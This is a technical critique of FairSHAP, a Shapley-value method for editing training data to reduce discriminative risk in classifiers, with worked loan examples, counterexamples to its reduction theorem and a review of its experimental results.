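Bian concludes that the references are reliably local. But a person's nearest neighbour can never be further away than a randomly chosen record from the same pool, so the comparison mostly confirms that the search works. More importantly, the encoding suggests that 1.56 is not a small distance. When two people differ in one categorical feature, two columns differ by 1 each, which alone puts them √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A distance of 1.56 is equivalent to one such mismatch plus a difference of 0.66 standard deviations in one numerical feature. The average distance on Census Income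 KDD is equivalent to nearly two mismatches.

Part of the distance may be unavoidable, because if the columns include sex, every match between the groups differs in sex. Still, categories cannot differ by a little, so it is hard to treat matches that differ in one as small steps. The encoding also determines how much each feature counts relative to the others. A different marital status counts as much as an age difference of 1.41 standard deviations, whether or not that makes sense for the decision.

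Euclidean distance becomes less informative as the number of columns grows. For difficult cases, Bian recommends reducing the number of dimensions before matching, or using sliced optimal transport, which compares the groups along many one-dimensional projections.

### Marginal and conditional substitution

All of these methods use marginal substitution, which means they copy in substitute values without checking that they fit the features that stay. Among the 200 applicants, nobody has an employment gap without also working part-time. Yet the split between the two features in the first row of the table, 0.200 and 0.125, depends entirely on how the formula scores people who have one but not the other. A classifier trained on these applicants would have had no examples of such people, so its scores for them would be little better than guesses.

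Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that mixing records distorts the data whenever the features depend on each other. If one part of a record comes from one file and the rest from another, chosen independently, the two parts are independent, so the mixed records can have the same distribution as the real ones only if the parts were already independent. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for averages of SHAP values but have to assume that mixed records stay within the range of the real data.

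One-hot encoding adds to the problem, because replacing its columns separately can produce somebody with two marital statuses or none. Hwang, Lee and colleagues point this out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) and keep the encoding inside the classifier, so that marital status remains a single player. *FairSHAP* works with the encoded columns, which also makes its threshold harder to reach, because a change from married to single involves two columns and the Shapley value divides the effect between them. If an effect of 0.08 splits evenly, each column gets 0.04 and *FairSHAP* flags neither.

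Conditional substitution avoids impossible records by drawing the absent values only from people who share the values that stay. SHAP's inventors originally defined it this way, according to Whitehouse and colleagues, but marginal substitution has since become dominant in research and software. One reason is that marginal substitution can be interpreted causally, as describing what happens to the score when someone sets the inputs to particular values.

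The disadvantage of conditional substitution is that it can credit a feature that the classifier never uses. Mohseni and colleagues have a short proof, which is general even though their subject is malware. Suppose a classifier receives two features, B and R, but uses only B, so that f(B, R) = g(B). For a person with the values b and r,

v(neither) = E[g(B)]

v(R) = E[g(B) | R = r]

v(B) = v(B and R) = g(b)

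where E[g(B)] is the average over everybody and E[g(B) | R = r] is the average over people who share this person's value of R. R can come first or second, so its Shapley value is

φ = ½ [v(R) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(B and R) − v(B)]

The second bracket is zero because R adds nothing once B is known. That leaves

φ = ½ (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

which is not zero if people with this value of R have a different average score from everybody else.

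For example, the sex-blind loan formula gives each of the 200 applicants 0.55 if they have an employment gap and part-time work, and 0.70 if they have neither. Here B is this employment history and R is sex. The average score is 0.6625 for everybody and 0.64 for women, so conditional substitution gives every woman a value of −0.01125 for her sex, even though the formula does not use it. If instead 40 of the men and 10 of the women had a gap and part-time work, the value would be +0.01125, so the sign depends on the applicants even when the classifier stays the same.

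Mohseni and colleagues also prove that when m features all reveal the same fact, each gets 1/m of the credit, even if the classifier uses only one. A developer could therefore make an important proxy look minor by adding copies of it to the data. In their experiment with a malware detector, 20 features lost 49.5% of their credit when an exact copy of each was added, close to the predicted half. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tree-based detector trained with the copies could have used some of them.

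The right kind of substitution depends on what one wants to know. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes between a feature on which the prediction function does not depend and a feature that carries no statistical information about the outcome. Marginal substitution always gives zero to the first kind. Conditional substitution responds to statistical information, so its value of −0.01125 correctly indicates that women tend to score lower. That value would be useful evidence of disparate impact, but not of disparate treatment, because the lender's formula does not depend on sex.

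Using a matched reference is a form of marginal substitution, so a feature the model does not use always gets a value of zero. Each hybrid record combines the features of two similar people, which makes absurd combinations less common but still possible.

### Estimating the values

An exact calculation of Shapley values has to score a hybrid record for every subset of the features. A classifier with d features has 2^d subsets, which is 16 for 4 features, 65,536 for 16 features and about 10³⁰ for 100 features. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample.

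Permutation sampling puts the features in a random order, starts from the reference record, copies in the person's values one at a time in that order, and records how much each one changes the model's output. It repeats this for M random orders and averages the changes for each feature. The typical error is proportional to 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

That error can easily change whether a value reaches the threshold. In the loan example, the employment gap adds either 0.10 or 0.25 to discriminative risk, depending on the order, so the standard deviation across orders is 0.075. If another feature had the same spread and a true value of 0.06, *FairSHAP* should flag it. But an estimate from ten random orders would fall below the 0.05 threshold about a third of the time, and an estimate from 100 orders would still fall below it about 9% of the time.

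KernelSHAP samples subsets rather than orders and fits a linear model to them. It looks for the values φₖ that minimise

Σ w(S) × [v(S) − (sum of φₖ over the features in S)]²

subject to the condition that all the φₖ together add up to the value of the full set. The sum runs over the sampled subsets, apart from the empty and full ones. The weight is

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

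where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight, since they show most clearly what a single feature adds or what its absence costs. If the sample includes every subset, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

For *FairSHAP* with nearest-neighbour matching and permutation sampling, Bian gives the running time as

O(nmd + (n + m) M d R C)

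Here n and m are the sizes of the two groups, R is the number of reference records for each hybrid, and C is the time the classifier takes to score one record. O(...) means the time grows in proportion to the expression. The first term is for matching, which measures the distance between every woman's record and every man's. Adult has 48,842 records, a third of them women's, so there are about 530 million distances. The second term is for computing the Shapley values. With 100 orders, 100 encoded columns and one reference per person, there are about 490 million hybrids, each of which needs two scores to get its discriminative risk.

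Tree-based classifiers have a much faster exact method, TreeSHAP. But it adds up the contributions of individual trees, and the absolute value in discriminative risk prevents such a sum.

Using a single matched reference is another way to shorten the calculation, because any feature on which the two records agree is a dummy player and can be left out without affecting the other values. Sex is also a dummy player when attributing discriminative risk. If a woman and her reference differ in eight other features, 256 hybrids are enough to compute exact values, however many features the dataset has. This works best when the players are the original features rather than the encoded columns.

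Bian compared three estimators on COMPAS and on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants. The third, SamplingSHAP, draws separate samples for each feature. The table shows the running time and the average discriminative risk after retraining.

| Estimator | German Credit: risk | Time | COMPAS: risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0.079 | – | 0.088 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.024 | 19 s | 0.063 | 40 s |
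| PermutationSHAP | 0.024 | 42 s | 0.060 | 382 s |
| SamplingSHAP | 0.027 | 224 s | 0.062 | 556 s |

The estimators reduce the risk by similar amounts, and KernelSHAP is by far the fastest. The group measures are less consistent. On German Credit the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.129 to 0.113 with KernelSHAP but rose to 0.169 with SamplingSHAP. The standard deviations across the five test runs are around 0.08, so neither change means much.

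The comparison doesn't show whether the three estimators flagged the same values. Estimators with similar averages can still lead to quite different edits, so a good average isn't enough for a developer who has to justify a change to a particular record.

### Variation between runs

Hwang and colleagues tested how much SHAP values change when the calculation is repeated. They used four datasets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit (the payment records of 45,000 borrowers), a census survey (the incomes of 45,960 people) and a diabetes study (the medical data of 392 patients). They trained five kinds of classifier on each dataset. They then kept each classifier fixed, explained every test record five times, each time with a new random background of 100 training records, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

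The variation was often greatest with FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The table gives its KernelSHAP results for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Top feature changed at least once in five runs | Top feature differed between two runs | Top three differed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

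Confident predictions were not immune. On Give Me Some Credit, the explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

The values changed less than the rankings. The overall distance between two runs almost never exceeded a benchmark that Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly allocated credit. This offers limited reassurance for *FairSHAP*, because their formula gives a benchmark of about 0.13 for their 16-feature version of German Credit. A value can therefore cross a threshold of 0.05 while the distance between runs stays well below the benchmark.

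One German Credit applicant, whom the classifier gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, shows what can happen. These are the results of five runs:

| Feature | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.065 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
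| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.084 |

Five of the six features have values above 0.05 in some runs and below it in others. If a developer applied *FairSHAP*'s threshold to these values, the random seed would largely determine which entries were replaced. This applicant is an extreme case, however. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

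The study attributes scores against random backgrounds, so its percentages do not carry over directly to *FairSHAP*. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 records on Give Me Some Credit cut the disagreement about the top three from 49% to 19%. Using a single matched reference removes the random background as a source of variation, but two others remain.

The first source of variation is the sampling of subsets. Hwang and colleagues also ran German Credit with all 790 training records as the background, so the background was not random. With the two neural networks, the top three features still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of comparisons for most ways of choosing the background, probably because KernelSHAP used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets.

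The second is the classifier. On the two small datasets, retraining it with a new random seed usually changed the explanations more than drawing a new background did. *FairSHAP* takes all its Shapley values from one trained classifier, so a developer who trained a slightly different one might edit different records.

Stability isn't sufficient either. Hwang and colleagues also used K-Means clustering to condense the background into representative records. The values then hardly changed between runs, but they often differed from those for the full background. With a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random backgrounds. A matched reference may be stable in the same unhelpful way, because the search returns the same man every time, but another man who is almost as close might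 lead to different edits.

With a fixed threshold, this variation matters most for values near it. Most of the variation would not change whether a value of 0.175 reaches the threshold, but it could for a value of 0.055. There may be many borderline cases, since most of the values that Bian counted when choosing the threshold lie between 0.01 and 0.05. A sensible precaution is to replace a value only if it reaches the threshold in at least four of five runs, which adapts a rule that Hwang and colleagues use to identify stable features. Repeating the runs can take a long time, as one of their configurations took about 24 hours for a single run on 9,000 test records.

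### Checks before editing

A developer can detect most of these problems before changing any data:

- List the features in which each person differs from the reference, as well as the distance. A pair that differs only in sex can never produce a flag. If a pair differs in many features, it may be better to leave the record alone than to copy values from a poor match.
- Count how many people share each reference. In the loan example, ten men would serve as references for 40 women, and an error in one man's record could affect several of theirs.
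- Look for hybrids with combinations of values that never occur in the training data, and treat all the columns of a one-hot encoding as one feature.
- Confirm that each person's values add up to L(x) − L(r), the difference between the two discriminative risks. KernelSHAP forces its values to add up to the total it is given, so a mismatch there points to a wrong reference or value function, not to sampling error.
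- Calculate exact values for a few hundred pairs that differ in only a few features, and compare them with the estimates. Then repeat the estimates with other random seeds.
- Repeat the attribution with the second-nearest reference and with a retrained classifier. If a flag disappears in either case, the evidence for replacing that person's value is weak.

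## Replacing the flagged values and retraining

Once every person has a reference and a set of Shapley values, *FairSHAP* compares each Shapley value with a threshold and either keeps the person's entry or replaces it with the reference's. This edit is simple, but its effect is harder to predict because a Shapley value averages over many hybrid records and the edit creates just one.

### The two algorithms

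Bian sets out the procedure as two algorithms, one inside the other. The outer algorithm splits the training data by the protected attribute, runs the inner algorithm on each group and joins the results. The inner algorithm edits one group and takes its references from the other. When it edits the women's records, it works like this:

1. Match the women with the men. This produces a table with a row for each woman and a column for each man, holding the weight of every possible pair.
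2. Calculate the Shapley values of each woman's features, using discriminative risk as the quantity to divide.
3. Find the man with the largest weight in each woman's row and copy his record into a reference table.
4. Copy the women's records and go through the copy entry by entry. Wherever φ ≥ T, overwrite the woman's value with the one in the reference table.

The outer algorithm then swaps the roles of men and women. Both runs start from the original data, so no man receives a value that the first run altered. The developer trains a new classifier on the combined records. The labels stay the same, and so does the column for sex, because its Shapley value is always zero. The new classifier still receives sex as an input, and it scores future applicants on their unedited data.

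Bian (2026), in *Bridging Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrates the procedure with five records, each with two features besides the protected attribute. Two of the records come from different groups and serve as each other's references. One has the values 8 and 280, and the other has 10 and 300. *FairSHAP* changes the first record's 8 to 10 and the second's 300 to 280, so both now contain 10 and 280 and differ only in the protected attribute.

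All mutual pairs behave in roughly this way. The two people's Shapley values have opposite signs, so a feature that reaches the threshold for one of them cannot reach it for the other. If *FairSHAP* edits the feature, both people end up with the value that adds less risk. But many pairs are not mutual. A man may be the nearest neighbour of ten women, but only one of them is his own reference, and the other nine don't affect his edits.

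The sign of the Shapley value matters when flagging features. An earlier version of Bian's main theorem defined the flagged features by absolute value, although the algorithm already used φ ≥ T. For the woman with a clean employment history, whose values are −0.175 and −0.125, a rule based on absolute value would copy her reference's gap and part-time work into her record and raise its risk from 0 to 0.30.

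### The threshold

T has the same units as the score. At the default of 0.05, *FairSHAP* replaces each value that accounts for at least five percentage points of the difference switching sex would make to the score.

To choose the default threshold, Bian sorted the absolute Shapley values from German Credit, COMPAS and Adult into bins 0.01 wide. Most lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and the counts level off around 0.05. Bian concludes that thresholds from 0.03 to 0.07 are a good compromise, because lower ones would replace many values that hardly contribute to the risk and higher ones would miss features that matter.

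This is weak evidence, because counting Shapley values shows how many edits a threshold would cause, but not how those edits affect a classifier. The counts also ignore sign, so they include negative values, which never lead to an edit. And if most of the values are below 0.05, a threshold of 0.05 can hardly capture "the majority of fairness-critical contributions", as Bian puts it, unless the small ones don't count as critical. Some graphs also show discriminative risk falling as the number of edits approaches the number that T = 0.05 allows. That is some reason not to set T higher, but it doesn't show whether T should be lower.

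In the same appendix, Bian wrongly writes that smaller thresholds give fewer edits and larger ones give more. The rule is φ ≥ T, so lowering T can only add edits. The appendix later gives the correct direction, but a developer who relied on the first statement would adjust T in the wrong direction. Bian also mentions computing time as a reason to avoid very small thresholds, but the saving must be slight because the software has to calculate all the Shapley values before it can compare any of them with T.

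A fixed threshold is stricter on some datasets than on others. On Default Credit, a dataset of credit card clients, the initial average discriminative risk is only 0.023. With the default threshold, a single feature must therefore contribute more than twice the average person's total risk before *FairSHAP* replaces its value. Bian suggests tuning T on a validation set (data set aside for such choices), which seems wiser than relying on the default.

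No threshold works well when many features share the risk. Suppose a woman has a risk of 0.30 that arises only when six features occur together, and her reference has none of them. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.05 and *FairSHAP* replaces all six, although replacing any one would have removed the whole risk. If the risk depends on seven features together, each gets about 0.043 and *FairSHAP* replaces none. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a similar model, in which each of d features gets f(x)/d regardless of its own value. The paper concludes that Shapley values are conceptually limited for models whose features interact, even when the features are statistically independent.

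### Editing the loan record

In the loan example, the woman's discriminative risk is 0.10G + 0.05P + 0.15GP = 0.30, with Shapley values of 0.175 for the gap and 0.125 for part-time work. At the default threshold, *FairSHAP* replaces both features with the values from her reference. The reference has neither a gap nor part-time work, so the risk of her edited record is 0. If she and the man are a mutual pair, his record doesn't change, since both of his Shapley values are negative.

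With T = 0.15, *FairSHAP* replaces only the gap. Subtracting the gap's Shapley value would leave a risk of 0.30 − 0.175 = 0.125, but a woman with part-time work and no gap actually has a risk of 0.05. The edit lowers the risk further because setting G to zero removes the whole 0.15GP term, while the gap's Shapley value includes only half of it.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose that the classifier treats a gap and part-time work as two signs of the same thing, and penalises women for either. Switching sex now moves the score by

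0.30G + 0.25P − 0.35GP

A woman with both has a risk of 0.20, slightly less than a woman with only one of them. Against the same reference as before, the Shapley values are

employment gap: (0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.125

part-time work: (0.25 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.075

With T = 0.10, *FairSHAP* replaces only the gap. The risk is expected to fall to 0.075 but rises to 0.25, because the model penalises part-time work alone more than part-time work combined with a gap.

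| Risk formula | T | Replaced | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10G + 0.05P + 0.15GP | 0.05 | both | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10G + 0.05P + 0.15GP | 0.15 | gap | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 0.30G + 0.25P − 0.35GP | 0.05 | both | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30G + 0.25P − 0.35GP | 0.10 | gap | 0.075 | 0.25 |

Under the second formula, a threshold of 0.15 would leave the record unchanged, with a risk of 0.20. Lowering T to 0.10 therefore raises the risk to 0.25, and lowering it further to 0.05 reduces the risk to 0. The default threshold, T = 0.05, can also raise the risk. If all three coefficients in the formula are half as large, the Shapley values are 0.0625 and 0.0375, so *FairSHAP* replaces only the gap, and the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.125.

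The Shapley value for the gap is the average of the 0.30 that her gap would add to the man's record and the −0.05 that it adds to her own, given that she also works part-time. Only the second number is relevant to editing her record, and its sign is opposite to the Shapley value's.

### The reduction theorem

Bian's theorem allows for this kind of error. Write L for the discriminative risk of a record, and let m be the number of values that *FairSHAP* replaces in it. Then

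L(after) = L(before) − (sum of the m Shapley values) + I

where I is the interaction residual, the actual risk after the edit minus the predicted risk. The equation is true by definition, since I is whatever makes the two sides equal. Each of the m Shapley values is at least T, so it follows that

L(after) ≤ L(before) − mT + I

The edit cannot increase the risk if I ≤ mT. In the harmful edit above, mT is 0.10 and I is 0.25 − 0.075 = 0.175, so the theorem permits a risk of up to 0.275.

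The earlier version of the theorem had no residual and stated that every replaced value would reduce the risk by at least T. The harmful edit is a counterexample. In the published abstract, Bian says the guarantee holds only "up to an interaction residual term", and the paper no longer guarantees a reduction of T per feature without a separate limit on I.

The residual is zero if *FairSHAP* replaces every feature that differs between the two records, because the edited record then has the same risk as the reference. It is also zero, whatever the threshold, if each feature adds a fixed amount to the risk regardless of the others. Game theorists call such a game inessential. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses Shapley residuals, an existing diagnostic that builds on this idea. The Shapley values of any game are the players'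 contributions in the nearest inessential game, and the Shapley residuals capture what that simpler game leaves out. With marginal substitution, which *FairSHAP* uses, these residuals reflect interactions in the model. They describe the whole game, whereas I is a single number for one edit.

*Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues that Shapley's framework implicitly assumes an additive structure, and that researchers often apply the formula mechanically once they have a value function. This general criticism seems to apply to the inference that replacing a feature will help because its Shapley value is large.

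*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a more pessimistic result. It covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the total and which treat additive models in the natural way. If the class of possible models is even moderately rich, we cannot conclude that using such a method is better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves when a feature changes. Avoiding this result requires strong assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm. Discriminative risk is itself a function of the features, so I see no reason why the result would not apply to it.

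*FairSHAP* does not have to rely on inference, though, because the developer can run the old classifier on the edited record, once for each sex, and discard the edit if the risk has gone up. This check would have caught the harmful edit.

### How large the residual can be

Bian argues that the residual is small when the matches are close. (The symbol I for the residual has nothing to do with income in the loan formula.) Let ε be the distance between the person and the reference, and let M be a limit on the curvature of L, which is how fast its slope changes, within a distance ε of the person's record. Then

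|I| ≤ (M/2 + M√m) × ε²

The proof compares the actual and predicted changes in L with the slope of L at the person's record. By Taylor's theorem, moving the flagged features to the reference's values changes L by the slope times the distance moved, with an error of at most Mε²/2. Each Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, each equal to the slope at some point between two hybrids times the difference between the person's value and the reference's. The slopes at those points differ from the slope at the person's record by at most Mε, so the errors over the m flagged features add up to at most M√m ε².

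Halving the distance therefore cuts the bound to a quarter but the Shapley values only to about half, so for close enough matches the residual should be negligible compared with them.

The main experiments, however, use XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so its score is constant within each region of the feature space and jumps at the boundaries. If L has no jump near a person's record, every hybrid has the same risk, all the Shapley values are zero and *FairSHAP* changes nothing. If L does jump there, it has no slope at the jump and no finite M exists. The bound therefore never covers an edit that *FairSHAP* makes with such a classifier. Bian deals with the kink that the absolute value puts in L, either by smoothing it or by assuming that the classifier favours the same sex throughout the neighbourhood, but neither remedy removes the jumps in the score.

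Close matches don't help when the classifier's output jumps at a threshold. Suppose the classifier counts a gap only if it lasted more than six months, and counts work as part-time below 30 hours a week. A woman with a gap of 6.1 months and a 29.9-hour week is almost identical to a man with 5.9 months and 30.1 hours, but their hybrids fall on different sides of the two thresholds. Under the second formula above, replacing only her gap still raises her risk from 0.20 to 0.25, and the residual is still 0.175.

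A smoother classifier could meet the premise. Bian also ran *FairSHAP* on German Credit and COMPAS with a support vector machine and with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. Even if the premise holds, the bound is useful only if M is small. The average distance between matched people in Adult is 1.56, so ε² is about 2.4. For a pair at that distance with one flagged feature, M would have to be below 0.014 to guarantee a residual under 0.05. M would be 0.15 in the original loan formula if G and P could take any value between 0 and 1.

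### Impossible records

The theorem treats an edited record as a point the classifier can score and doesn't require it to describe a possible person. The one-hot columns that produce impossible hybrids can also produce impossible training records. These records are worse because the new classifier learns from them, whereas the software discards the hybrids after scoring.

Suppose a married woman's reference is a single man. If a decision tree uses only the "married" column, that column gets the whole Shapley value and the "single" column gets zero. *FairSHAP* then changes "married" from 1 to 0 and leaves "single" at 0, so the woman has no marital status. If the tree uses only the "single" column, she ends up both married and single.

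Copying whole categories would prevent this, though not every contradiction. Adult has a feature for a person's role in the household, with "husband" and "wife" among its values, so a woman whose reference is a married man could be relabelled "husband". It also records education twice, as a category and as a number, so changing one could contradict the other. A developer can treat such features as a single player and copy them together. The threshold then applies to their combined effect, so the set of flagged features may change.

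An edited record can also be false even when its values are possible. The woman in the loan example did have an employment gap, but her edited record shows none. That may be acceptable in data used only for training, but the lender should keep the original and a log of the changes so that nobody later mistakes the edited version for her employment history.

### Retraining

The reduction theorem applies to the old classifier on edited records. The developer wants a new classifier that treats real applicants fairly, and their records won't be edited. A reduction in the first setting doesn't guarantee one in the second.

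Suppose a new pool has 100 men and 100 women, all with high incomes, and the original loan formula fits the past perfectly for everyone in it. Forty of the women have both an employment gap and part-time work, and nobody else has either. Of those 40 women, 10 (25%) repaid. The repayment rate was 70% for both the other women (42 of 60) and the men (70 of 100). Each of the 40 women gets a reference with the same label but neither a gap nor part-time work. At the default threshold, *FairSHAP* replaces both values in all 40 records and changes nothing else. Under the old formula, the risk of every edited record falls from 0.30 to 0, and the residual is zero.

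In the edited data nobody has a gap or part-time work. The only feature that still varies is sex, and 52 of the 100 women repaid, compared with 70 of the men. A new classifier that learns these rates gives every woman 0.52 and every man 0.70. For the real applicants, this is much worse:

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average discriminative risk | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Women approved at a cut-off of 0.6 | 60 | 0 |
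| Men approved at a cut-off of 0.6 | 100 | 100 |

This happened because *FairSHAP* removed the features that went with the women's defaults but kept the default labels. Thirty of the 40 edited women had defaulted, so the default rate among women with clean employment histories rose from 30% to 48%. The men's rate stayed at 30%, and only sex could account for the difference. Matching people with the same label doesn't prevent this, because it makes each edited record plausible by itself but doesn't control how many defaulting women end up with the same features.

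The example is extreme, because it edits 40% of the women and leaves the classifier no other feature to use. In Bian's experiments the edits were far sparser, and average discriminative risk on unedited test data fell for every dataset. Still, the developer can check for the problem before retraining by comparing each group's rate of favourable labels, among records with similar features, before and after the edits. If the gap between the rates has widened, the protected attribute now predicts the label better, and the new classifier is more likely to use it than the old one was.

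### The bound on the demographic parity gap

The bound given earlier rests on much weaker assumptions. Under that bound, the gap in average scores cannot exceed the smaller of the two groups' average discriminative risks plus the total variation distance TV. It requires two groups and scores between 0 and 1, and it holds for any classifier, including retrained and tree-based ones.

The proof first changes the women's recorded sex to male, which changes their average score by at most their average discriminative risk. The classifier now scores everyone as a man, so any remaining difference between the women's and men's average scores can only come from their other features and is at most TV. Scoring everyone as a woman gives the same bound with the men's average risk in place of the women's, so the smaller of the two risks applies.

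A uniform reduction in discriminative risk lowers an upper limit on the demographic parity gap, but not necessarily the gap itself, so Bian's inference that the gap decreases correspondingly doesn't follow. The abstract is worded more cautiously and describes the decrease as something that happens in practice.

TV must also be measured on the people the classifier will score. In the retraining example, the edits make the women's and men's training records identical apart from sex and the labels, so TV is zero in the edited data, but it is still 0.40 among the real applicants. The correct bound for the new classifier is therefore 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58. A developer who used TV from the edited data would wrongly get 0.18.

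In real data, TV may be so large that the bound hardly limits anything. If 60% of the men and none of the women have "husband" as their household role, that value alone makes TV at least 0.60. By comparison, the demographic parity gap between men and women in Adult is only 0.18 before any repair.

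## What the experiments show

Bian tested *FairSHAP* on German Credit, COMPAS, Adult, Census Income KDD and Default Credit. Sex was the protected attribute in all five, and COMPAS was tested again with race. The classifier was XGBoost with its default settings, and the threshold T was 0.05. Each result is an average from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. *FairSHAP* edits only the training parts. The procedure took up to three minutes on German Credit and about an hour on Adult.

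### Results on unedited records

The table gives the averages over the five folds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Discriminative risk | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | original | 66.50 (2.57) | 0.0785 (0.0211) | 0.0512 (0.0346) | 0.1287 (0.0590) |
| | retrained | 66.30 (2.75) | 0.0243 (0.0112) | 0.0301 (0.0347) | 0.1126 (0.0783) |
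| COMPAS, sex | original | 66.98 (0.51) | 0.0883 (0.0064) | 0.1548 (0.0241) | 0.1243 (0.0510) |
| | retrained | 66.09 (1.06) | 0.0629 (0.0091) | 0.1326 (0.0407) | 0.0985 (0.0603) |
| COMPAS, race | original | 65.80 (0.98) | 0.0827 (0.0035) | 0.1968 (0.0179) | 0.1776 (0.0473) |
| | retrained | 66.02 (0.69) | 0.0553 (0.0058) | 0.1861 (0.0193) | 0.1729 (0.0460) |
| Adult, sex | original | 87.22 (0.33) | 0.0315 (0.0037) | 0.1805 (0.0066) | 0.0735 (0.0275) |
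| | retrained | 86.92 (0.46) | 0.0273 (0.0047) | 0.1558 (0.0130) | 0.0393 (0.0254) |
| Census Income KDD, sex | original | 93.77 (0.26) | 0.0767 (0.0011) | 0.0012 (0.0008) | 0.0012 (0.0008) |
| | retrained | 93.81 (0.29) | 0.0732 (0.0020) | 0.0008 (0.0007) | 0.0006 (0.0008) |
| Default Credit, sex | original | 81.41 (0.59) | 0.0226 (0.0019) | 0.0335 (0.0072) | 0.0348 (0.0211) |
| | retrained | 81.45 (0.50) | 0.0214 (0.0026) | 0.0306 (0.0054) | 0.0216 (0.0164) |

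All three measures of unfairness fell in all six cases, with few changes to the training data. *FairSHAP* replaced between 1.1% and 1.6% of the training values on German Credit and COMPAS, 0.12% on Adult, and less than 0.05% on the other two datasets. If Adult has about 100 encoded columns, 0.12% is roughly 4,700 values across 39,000 training records.

The reductions in discriminative risk on German Credit and COMPAS are large compared with the variation between folds. So is the drop in Adult's demographic parity gap. Adult's discriminative risk, on the other hand, fell by only 0.0042, which is about one standard deviation, and the change on Default Credit is smaller still. (Comparing the two classifiers fold by fold might detect smaller improvements than these standard deviations suggest.)

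The group gaps on German Credit are very noisy. The dataset has 1,000 applicants, so each test fold has 200, and at most 100 of them belong to the smaller group. Changing a single decision therefore moves that group's approval rate by at least one percentage point, and changing two could account for the whole improvement in the demographic parity gap.

On Census Income KDD, the gap between men and women was only 0.0012, so there was hardly anything to repair. Such a small gap is surprising in census data about income, and probably means that the classifier puts nearly everyone in the same class.

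Bian also measured predictive quality parity, which compares how often favourable predictions are correct in each group. The gap between groups widened in four of the six cases, for example from 0.134 to 0.185 on German Credit and from 0.027 to 0.047 on Adult. This can easily happen when two groups have different rates of favourable outcomes, because approving more people from the group with the lower rate tends to make its approvals less reliable. Results again vary widely between folds, especially on German Credit.

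Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, and by 0.3 or less on German Credit and Adult. Bian writes that accuracy improved on COMPAS, but it improved only with race as the protected attribute. None of the three increases in accuracy is larger than the variation between folds.

The text of the paper also gives larger reductions in discriminative risk than the averages imply:

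| Data | Reduction according to the text | Reduction in the average |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | up to 80% | 69% |
| COMPAS | nearly 40% | 29% (sex), 33% (race) |
| Adult | around 20% | 13% |
| Default Credit | around 20% | 5% |
| Census Income KDD | about 5% | 5% |

The text describes a graph of percentage reductions, and averaging the reductions from each fold can give a different result from comparing two averages. But the original risk on COMPAS varies so little between folds that this could change the 29% by only a percentage point or two. "Up to 80%" may refer to the best fold. The figures in the last column are safer to use.

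### What the Shapley values add to matching

Bian used an ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, to separate the effect of the Shapley values from that of the matching. The first variant replaces randomly chosen entries with random values from the same column. The second matches people across groups and takes replacement values from the reference data, as *FairSHAP* does, but chooses which entries to replace at random. Both make about as many edits as *FairSHAP*.

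| Edits | German Credit: risk | COMPAS, sex: risk | COMPAS, race: risk | Adult: risk | Adult: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0785 | 0.0883 | 0.0827 | 0.0315 | 0.1805 |
| Random | 0.0709 | 0.0903 | 0.0748 | 0.0332 | 0.1842 |
| Matched, entries picked at random | 0.0640 | 0.0721 | 0.0711 | 0.0278 | 0.1816 |
| *FairSHAP* | 0.0243 | 0.0629 | 0.0553 | 0.0273 | 0.1558 |

On German Credit, choosing entries by Shapley value accounts for 73% of the total reduction in discriminative risk. The share is 58% on COMPAS by race, 36% on COMPAS by sex and 12% on Adult, where picking entries at random did almost as well (0.0278 against 0.0273). Bian suggests that the advantage shrinks on large datasets because one-hot encoding produces so many columns that the important ones are hard to find with KernelSHAP. That would be another reason to treat each original feature as a single player.

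The demographic parity gap on Adult shows the opposite pattern. Matching with random entries left it unchanged, while *FairSHAP* cut it to 0.1558. The equal opportunity gap stayed at 0.076 with random entries and fell to 0.039 with *FairSHAP*. These drops are puzzling because *FairSHAP* selects edits to lower discriminative risk, without using either gap. Perhaps the edits made the classifier rely less on some other feature that differs between men and women, or moved some scores just across the cut-off. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

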